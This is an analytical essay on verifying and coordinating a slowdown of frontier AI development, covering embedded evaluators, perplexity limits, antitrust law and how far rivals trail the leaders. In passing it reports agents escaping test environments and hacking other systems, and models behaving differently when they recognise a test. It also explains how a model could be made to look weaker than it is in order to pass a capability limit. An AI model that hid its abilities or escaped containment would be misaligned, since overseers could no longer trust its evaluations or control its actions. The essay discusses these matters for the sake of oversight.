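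Companies already hold most of the data that could determine the size of the effect. The most useful records would be training schedules written before a company decided to pause, along with a log of when each job stopped and restarted and how the chips were used in the meantime. If a run was planned for November but started in January, the records would show a delay in pretraining. The log would also show whether researchers used those weeks to improve the training recipe or to train something else. Regular test results for unreleased models, on the same tasks and dated by when training finished, would show whether capability gains were also delayed.

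A company could measure what its newest model adds to research by running a randomized trial during a waiting period, giving the model to some capability teams and not to others, although this would make the wait less effective. METR tried something similar with software developers using AI tools. Its results became unreliable because some developers declined to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. A company could avoid part of this problem by assigning the teams and projects itself.

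Anthropic's waiting period allows a simpler test without breaking the rule. For 14 days researchers work with older models, and on the fifteenth day they get the new one. If they then find improvements much faster, the wait was holding research back, and if their rate hardly changes, it had little effect on research. One wait could coincide with a lucky discovery, so the company would have to publish these rates for several models in a row.

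## Checking that a slowdown is real

The developer itself holds the records that would show whether it has slowed down. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to January, its rivals could see that no new model had appeared, but a run started in November wouldn't have produced one by then either. To confirm the delay, a rival would need to know that Anthropic hadn't started a large run, that it wasn't using a series of smaller runs for the same purpose, and what it was using its chips for instead. To confirm the 14-day wait, a rival would need to know which models each research team was using.

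Anthropic won't hand such records to a competitor, because they would also reveal how it trains its models. To get around this, developers have proposed either letting an outsider read the records or agreeing on a measure of capability that each of them can publish.

### The bank-supervision model

Amodei's September plan includes outsiders called embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place alongside staff in banks. They would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

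Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need such deep access. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Final tests are even less useful for checking pace, because they measure how capable a model is, but not when the company finished it or what its researchers have done with it since.

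METR tried a limited form of inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so it could examine the risks from agents that the companies used themselves. The exercise covered one month, so it couldn't have verified that a slowdown lasted.

### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and announced the first team on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

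Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can make METR remove confidential information, but METR may then disclose that it removed something and whether its findings depended on what it removed.

Anthropic made METR remove most of the key evidence from its November assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

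The access has already led to one disagreement about whether a trigger was met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Without evaluators, Anthropic would have made this judgment alone.

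### Who pays, and who can send them away

Gyges (2026) makes the harshest criticism of the arrangement, concluding in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. In August, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has plenty of other money. But Gyges traces some of its funding back toward Anthropic. A RAND program gave METR $10 million that came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive works there. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

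These ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. They are a bigger problem for questions of judgment, such as how much AI speeds up research, than for questions of fact. A friendly evaluator could easily interpret mixed evidence in Anthropic's favor, but would find it much harder to deny a training run that many employees knew about.

Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company of thousands. Whether it is too small also depends on the task. Six people with access to the right records could tell whether a run on tens of thousands of chips had started. But they couldn't track which researchers and agents used the newest model over 14 days unless Anthropic logged this automatically and let them inspect the logs.

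The comparison with banks is weakest on authority. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. American supervisors can also order a bank to change its practices, a power METR lacks. But METR can publish its findings, while the supervisors keep most of theirs secret.

In a slowdown among rivals, a monitor's ability to publish may matter more than its authority, because the rivals can penalize a violation themselves by speeding up again. If Anthropic sent METR away, its rivals could treat that as a sign that the slowdown was over. This works only if METR is allowed to announce its departure immediately.

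### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House Accord, but not the September promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

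According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

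Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limits its work. Soon afterward, on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. An evaluator with this right can at least stop a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a complete one.

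None of this checks OpenAI's pace. The company describes the four groups' task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they could complete it thoroughly without learning how many training runs OpenAI had started. Google and Meta have promised outside auditors or evaluators under the accord, but it doesn't require employee-like access or checks on pace.

### Whether there is anything precise to check

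Evaluators disagree about how they should work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, replies in effect in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators are competent.

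Promises about pace can be specific enough to check. For example, "we will not start pretraining before January" is either true or false, while "our models are safe enough" is too vague to verify. A capability limit can be equally precise if developers agree on how to measure capability.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki proposed perplexity as that measure in November. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a loss of 0.5 natural-log units gives a perplexity of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's assigns a 100-token passage a probability about 22,000 times as high.

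Pachocki believes that progress in predicting text drives most other advances in AI, so a limit on perplexity would hold back new abilities without anyone having to list them. Stanciuc reported that the better monitoring developers would need before crossing the limit might be a successor to today's checks on a model's written reasoning. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

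Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute as the measure for a limit, because perplexity also reflects better pretraining methods, but who wasn't sure it was the right measure. Developers can also predict loss from small experiments, so they would know before a large run whether it was likely to cross the limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

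The main problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the higher-scoring o3.

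Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic's models practice tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

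The first objection is convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even an incomplete limit could slow progress. Ivanov infers from open-weight models that a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace, though this result may not transfer to the leading developers. If it did transfer, and also applied to time horizons, the doubling time of those horizons could rise from 3.6 months to about seven.

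Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on pretraining perplexity for similar reasons but prefer other ways of slowing down. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AIs despite the limit. Developers would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, these methods could cause a sudden jump in capability, so Larsen and colleagues would limit research on them too.

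### How to make a model look weak

Companies usually want their models to score high on tests, but under a limit they want low scores, and hiding an ability is easier than faking one. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

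An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to spot. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. If the company divides the passage into 200 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.5 and the perplexity is 1.65. If it uses longer tokens and needs only 160, the average is 0.625 and the perplexity is 1.87, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. The choice of text also affects the loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data in their own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves.

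Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a common set of texts for every company. Detecting a deliberately weakened model would take more work. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would also have to decide difficult cases, such as a company switching from predicting one token at a time to predicting several. A published score is therefore not enough to verify a limit without someone working inside the company.

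### Other yardsticks

Every measure of pace misses something, and the ones that miss least require the deepest access.

| Yardstick | What an outsider needs to see | What it misses | How a developer could appear slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and records of what they run | Better methods | Split one run into several |
| Perplexity | The pretrained model, its code and its data | Reinforcement learning and tools | Make the model predict text worse |
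| Test results | The strongest internal model | Abilities the tests don't cover | Train the model to fail |
| Share of research done by AI | Staff, internal tools and detailed work records | Progress from human ideas and more chips | Credit AI's work to people |

A limit on compute is the easiest to verify, but it can be too loose to matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at that level would have let Anthropic train all of those models. The same cap would also allow more capable models as methods improved. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

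Test results capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and anyone can test a model that is sold to the public. However, tests become too easy as models improve, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use. Scores are also better for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them, which makes it difficult to use scores to limit how fast capabilities advance.

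The share of research done by AI most closely tracks the concern Amodei and Kaplan share, which is recursive self-improvement without human oversight. It is also the hardest to measure. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't mean it does 80% of the research. An evaluator has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain even though the company had shared extensive non-public data. A waiting period doesn't require this estimate because it forbids a particular use of a particular model, and an evaluator can check the records for that use.

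### Keeping trade secrets

Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as compute and training details, because competitors could use it. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Both companies published their curves anyway, so at least some of this information is less sensitive than developers' past secrecy implied.

An evaluator can often protect a developer's secrets by publishing its conclusion without the evidence. If METR read Anthropic's schedules and reported only that no pretraining run for the next model had begun, competitors would learn almost nothing that Anthropic hadn't already announced. The same method works for checking whether a run stayed under a compute limit or whether a research team used a forbidden model. It works badly for estimating how much AI is accelerating research, because the answer depends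 on interpretation and outsiders need the evidence to judge it.

Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but developers will share less with an evaluator if they have reason to doubt its security.

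### Checks between countries

Amodei puts checks between countries in the last step of his plan and says only that governments should take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions in his second essay. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but each side learns only what the other chooses to report.

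Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work freely inside its leading companies. Inspectors could more easily count chips, which would let them verify a limit on a country's total compute. But a count doesn't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors couldn't use it to verify a promise to reserve that compute for safety research or serving customers.

Some Chinese models can be checked without any cooperation, because their developers publish the parameters of the pretrained model and anyone can measure its perplexity on any text, as Ivanov did. For a secret model, inspectors could bring a sealed text, watch the developer run the model on it, and leave with only the perplexity. But this would measure only the model that the developer chose to show them. To rule out a stronger model elsewhere, the inspectors would have to account for the chips that could have trained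 it.

### What outsiders can verify now

Anyone can verify that a company hasn't released a model, but this is poor evidence that its development has slowed. Anthropic's new curves include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2. So Anthropic has paused general releases, but the models available to its own staff have kept getting more capable.

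Lower spending on chips would show up in the accounts that Anthropic must file as a listed company, though only after the quarter ended. OpenAI isn't listed, so outsiders would have to rely on its suppliers' figures.

METR's team can verify Anthropic's delay in pretraining if it can see the training schedule and is allowed to report what it finds. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only partly verifiable. Records can show who used the new model, but researchers may still use it for safety work, and someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Nobody can yet verify a capability limit, because developers haven't agreed on the limit, the text of a shared commitment or who would judge compliance. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

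If OpenAI stopped training again, as it did in September, its rivals would have to take its word for it. A mutual slowdown needs checks on every developer involved, but so far only Anthropic has let in evaluators whose job includes checking whether it keeps its commitments.

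## Antitrust law, government policy and developers outside an agreement

The leading American developers would face a legal obstacle even if they could check one another's compliance perfectly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Agreements between rivals to supply less are a classic violation, and a pact to develop AI more slowly looks much like such an agreement.

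### How a joint pause could break the law

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

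A safety motive might not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would be making nearly the same argument, that competition makes their products unsafe. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not the developers' customers. But a company would have to join the agreement before any court had ruled on the question, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damages.

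The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme comes in several versions:

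| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because the companies have agreed on nothing |
| Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

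Outside checks, penalties for cheating and a duty to notify rivals make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A vaguer pact would be safer in court but easier for the companies to ignore.

Antitrust law leaves more room for the kind of restraint described in the repeated games, where each company watches its rivals and decides for itself. Courts don't infer an agreement from similar behavior alone, so the overlapping pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August probably created little legal risk. A company can announce a waiting period and hope that others copy it, but calling them first to settle the terms would be much riskier.

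### The subscribers' lawsuit

The September calls for a slowdown led to a lawsuit within a week. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18 and asked to represent all paying subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal deal, mainly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They say slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

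The plaintiffs also treat the employees' July statement as an early part of the coordination, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They object to rivals that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

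The subscribers' case looks weak on the facts. None of the four leaders publicly promised the others a particular delay, and Amodei asked for the government's help. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, so subscribers would struggle to show what they had lost.

Damages to subscribers might also be affordable. Suppose a pact reduced the value of ten million $20-a-month subscriptions by a tenth for a year. Subscribers would lose $240 million, and tripled damages would come to $720 million, about four days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Business customers could claim much more, though, and even a failed lawsuit can take years and force companies to hand over internal messages. Lawyers therefore have reason to advise against joint talks that a court might have allowed.

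### Safety standards

Developers face less antitrust risk when they cooperate on safety without agreeing to limit their activities. Safety initiatives and common standards can promote competition, according to PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026), and courts would usually judge them under the rule of reason. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

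Uncertainty about antitrust law may still limit what developers try. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw antitrust scrutiny. Tests on unreleased models would be more useful for pacing, since developers could find dangers in a model before they built the next model on it.

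A standard can slow companies without dictating how fast they work. If every developer must run the same six weeks of tests before a release, releases may come later, but companies can still compete to pass the tests sooner. A shared cap on capability, such as the perplexity limit that Pachocki proposed, would be harder to defend because it restricts how good the products may be. Courts would also have reason to examine who wrote a standard. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

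### What would remove the risk

Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

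New antitrust guidance would be the quickest way to help developers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies are now updating those guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopt it. Most of the antitrust experts whom the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted this kind of guidance. One worried that technology would soon make an exemption written by Congress obsolete.

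Federal guidance would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing companies, because they don't have to follow the federal agencies' enforcement policy. The subscribers could have filed the same lawsuit even if the Justice Department had approved the September statements.

Only Congress can close that gap. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs may recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes extending it to temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*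 (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security risks. A law limited to shared information or security work would still leave a joint pause open to antitrust liability.

The most complete solution would be a law ordering developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' price-fixing gave the companies no immunity. If the White House hosted talks on slowing AI development, the companies would still need legal authority for any agreement they reached.

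The administration has been unsympathetic so far. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He called this a personal opinion. A senior American official was more open that month, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

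Ferguson's suspicion has some economic logic, because when companies agree to supply less, newcomers can usually take their customers unless regulation keeps them out. An antitrust exemption combined with expensive rules could therefore protect the leaders more than either would alone. Amodei's proposed law would reduce this danger by not applying its rules to companies well behind the frontier. Congress could reduce it further by limiting any antitrust exemption to safety measures that a public body has approved and can end.

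### The American government

President Trump's opposition weakens voluntary restraint more than any other government position. He rejected the September calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Fortune reported that he called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which promotes audits but doesn't limit speed. Flu researchers kept to their pause partly because they depended on public money and expected new government rules, whereas AI developers who slow down now have no such rules to wait for.

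Other officials see rapid competition as an American strength. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2025 that open markets would help the United States lead the global AI race. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier developers kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

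However, more competitors can make a slowdown harder. In Gan's model, a company would need a cut in total hazard of about 8.3% to be persuaded to wait another month when there are three companies, and about 16% when there are five. Competition still has benefits, including lower prices and less concentrated power, but a government that wants both many developers and a slower pace would need to set the pace itself.

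David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation weakens efforts at restraint, because any company that asks for a common rule then appears to want protection from competitors. It applies better to an exemption for today's leading companies than to a speed limit that would mainly bind them.

The hotline with China for reporting AI incidents helps slightly, because officials who regularly exchange reports may find it easier to negotiate a more demanding agreement. So far, though, it gives an American developer no reason to believe that a Chinese rival would match its restraint.

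Some members of Congress want to go much further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. EconoTimes argues that a voluntary slowdown could help companies delay such laws. Fear of strict laws also motivated the chemical and nuclear industries to regulate themselves, but this fear motivates companies only while they think such a law could pass. Trump's opposition makes passage less likely for now.

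### Europe and the courts

The powers the European Commission gained in August strengthen promises about safety more than promises about pace. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale. That gives a developer a reason to finish its safety tests before it sells a model in Europe, but it could still use the model in its own research in the United States.

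The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If the Commission showed that it does not, it could influence models before their release, when most decisions about pace are made.

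European officials might still object to a private agreement to slow down. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. Developers that sell worldwide would need a joint slowdown to be lawful in Europe as well as in the United States.

In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the plaintiffs won, a court could order all five companies to stop, and none would have to collude with the others or worry that they would continue. The lawsuit could therefore be the most powerful restraint, but a judge may be reluctant to halt an entire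 industry's research under a general business law.

The lawsuit could make executives less candid. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so lawyers may advise those leaders to say less about the dangers. Voluntary restraint depends partly on such statements, because a company is more likely to slow down if it believes its rivals are worried too.

California filed a narrower case four days later. The state alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such cases encourage restraint because a careless developer may have to pay for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have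 complied with AI safety laws.

The companies therefore face lawsuits both for agreeing to slow down and for failing to slow down. A company could reduce both risks by slowing down on its own, but it would then fall behind its competitors.

### How far behind the outsiders are

A pact among the leading American developers wouldn't bind anyone else. The best-known outsiders are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their best model was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in October, and Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

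Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so by that measure a six-month lead means the leader can do tasks about three times as long, and a 12-month lead means tasks ten times as long. The true gap may be larger because Anthropic hasn't released its best model, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

The case against slowing down is that companies outside the agreement would use the time to catch up. A company that passed the American leaders could set its own safety standards, and its government could gain a military advantage. If it also released its model's parameters, as several Chinese developers do, nobody could withdraw them later, and the American companies' safeguards would offer little protection from the world's most capable model.

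Amodei argues in his second essay that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees and supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, including the Chip Security bill. Tighter chip controls could slow Chinese developers while American ones take more time over safety.

### How much followers depend on leaders

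Followers might also slow down because they learn from the leaders. They can train their models on a stronger model's answers, copy published methods and use the leaders' coding agents in their own research. They also save time by knowing which ideas work. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

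Some evidence suggests that trailing developers depend on the leading ones. MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress implies that reaching a known level of capability is much easier than reaching it first. American safeguards against distillation also reportedly helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and they would have had little effect if the company did most of its research independently.

But Chinese developers also make advances of their own, as the efficiency that Z.AI reports for GLM-5.4 suggests. A company that caught up would have no stronger model to learn from through distillation, but it might then put more effort into original research. Nobody has measured what share of a follower's progress depends on the leaders, and that share probably differs between companies.

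### A leader at half speed

A calculation shows how much this share matters. Suppose a follower is eight months behind the leader, and both companies normally progress at the same speed. Measured in months of normal progress, the follower's capability starts at 0 and the leader's at 8. If the leader then slows to half speed for a year, it reaches 14.

A follower that doesn't depend on the leader continues at full speed and reaches 12, which puts it only two months of normal progress behind. When the leader returns to full speed, the gap stays at two months, so the slowdown permanently reduces the leader's lead by three quarters.

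A follower that depends entirely on the leader reaches each level eight months after the leader did. For the first eight months of the slowdown, it copies what the leader achieved beforehand, so it moves at full speed and reaches level 8. After that it has only the leader's slower progress to copy, and it ends the year at level 10, four months of normal progress behind the leader. Over the next eight months, the leader moves at full speed again while the follower copies the rest of the slow year's progress, and the gap returns to eight months.

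In the middle row of the table, half of the follower's speed comes from its own research, and the other half depends on the leader's speed eight months earlier.

| Follower's dependence on the leader | Gap after the slow year | Gap eight months after it ends | When the follower would catch up if the leader stayed at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 2 months | After 16 months |
| Half | 3 months | 5 months | After 24 months |
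| Complete | 4 months | 8 months | Never |

The leader's time horizon starts out about 4.7 times as long as the follower's. After the slow year, it is about 1.5 times as long if the follower is independent and 2.2 times as long if the follower is fully dependent. The gap shrinks at first even if the follower is fully dependent, because the follower can still learn from the leader's earlier work. Dependence mainly lets the leader recover its lead afterwards.

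The follower may also be slower than the leader even in normal times. If a chip shortage holds an independent follower to 80% of the leader's normal speed, it makes 9.6 months of progress in the year the leader runs at half speed, and ends that year 4.4 months behind. Without the slowdown, the gap would have grown to 10.4 months. But if AI is speeding up the leader's research, running at half speed could set the leader back more than this calculation shows, because the leader would also lose some of that acceleration.

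### What the leaders' own measures would cost

The measures Anthropic has adopted are far too small to eliminate an eight-month lead. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay they cause range from a few days to about two weeks by the time AI fully automates AI research, so even a completely independent follower would still be more than seven months behind.

A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would use up more of the lead. If followers were independent and faced no such rule, the same group's estimates imply that the wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead by the time AI fully automated AI research, and about 44% to 63% by the time AI automated nearly all white-collar work. So Amodei's reassurance about the lead is well founded for a short wait, but less so for a speed limit that lasts for years.

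How a company slows down also affects what its followers can learn. If it withholds a model from the public but uses it in research, the company keeps advancing while followers can't copy the model's answers. Anthropic's pause in general releases could therefore slow Anthropic less than it slows followers that depend on its models. If a company slows its research but keeps releasing its best models, followers have more time to learn from each one.

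Developers much less than eight months behind are a more immediate problem. If the leader goes at half speed, an independent rival six weeks behind catches up in 12 weeks. An agreement must therefore include every company near the frontier, or the closest one left out will soon take the lead. But the more of the market an agreement covers, the less competition remains and the harder the agreement is to defend under antitrust law. A law that set the same rule for every developer near the frontier would avoid both problems within the United States.

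### Agreements with other governments

Bringing in Chinese developers would require an agreement between governments. Amodei described several possible agreements with authoritarian states in his September essay, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible, in his view, was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

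Amodei argued that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The comparison supports the idea that rivals can accept a limit without trusting each other. But inspectors could count missiles, whereas a country could hide a better algorithm. A small lead in AI might also grow by itself, unlike a small lead in missiles.

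A shared limit would remove the leader's main reason to fear slowing down. If the follower in the calculation also went at half speed for the year, it would reach 6 while the leader reached 14, so the gap would still be eight months of normal progress.
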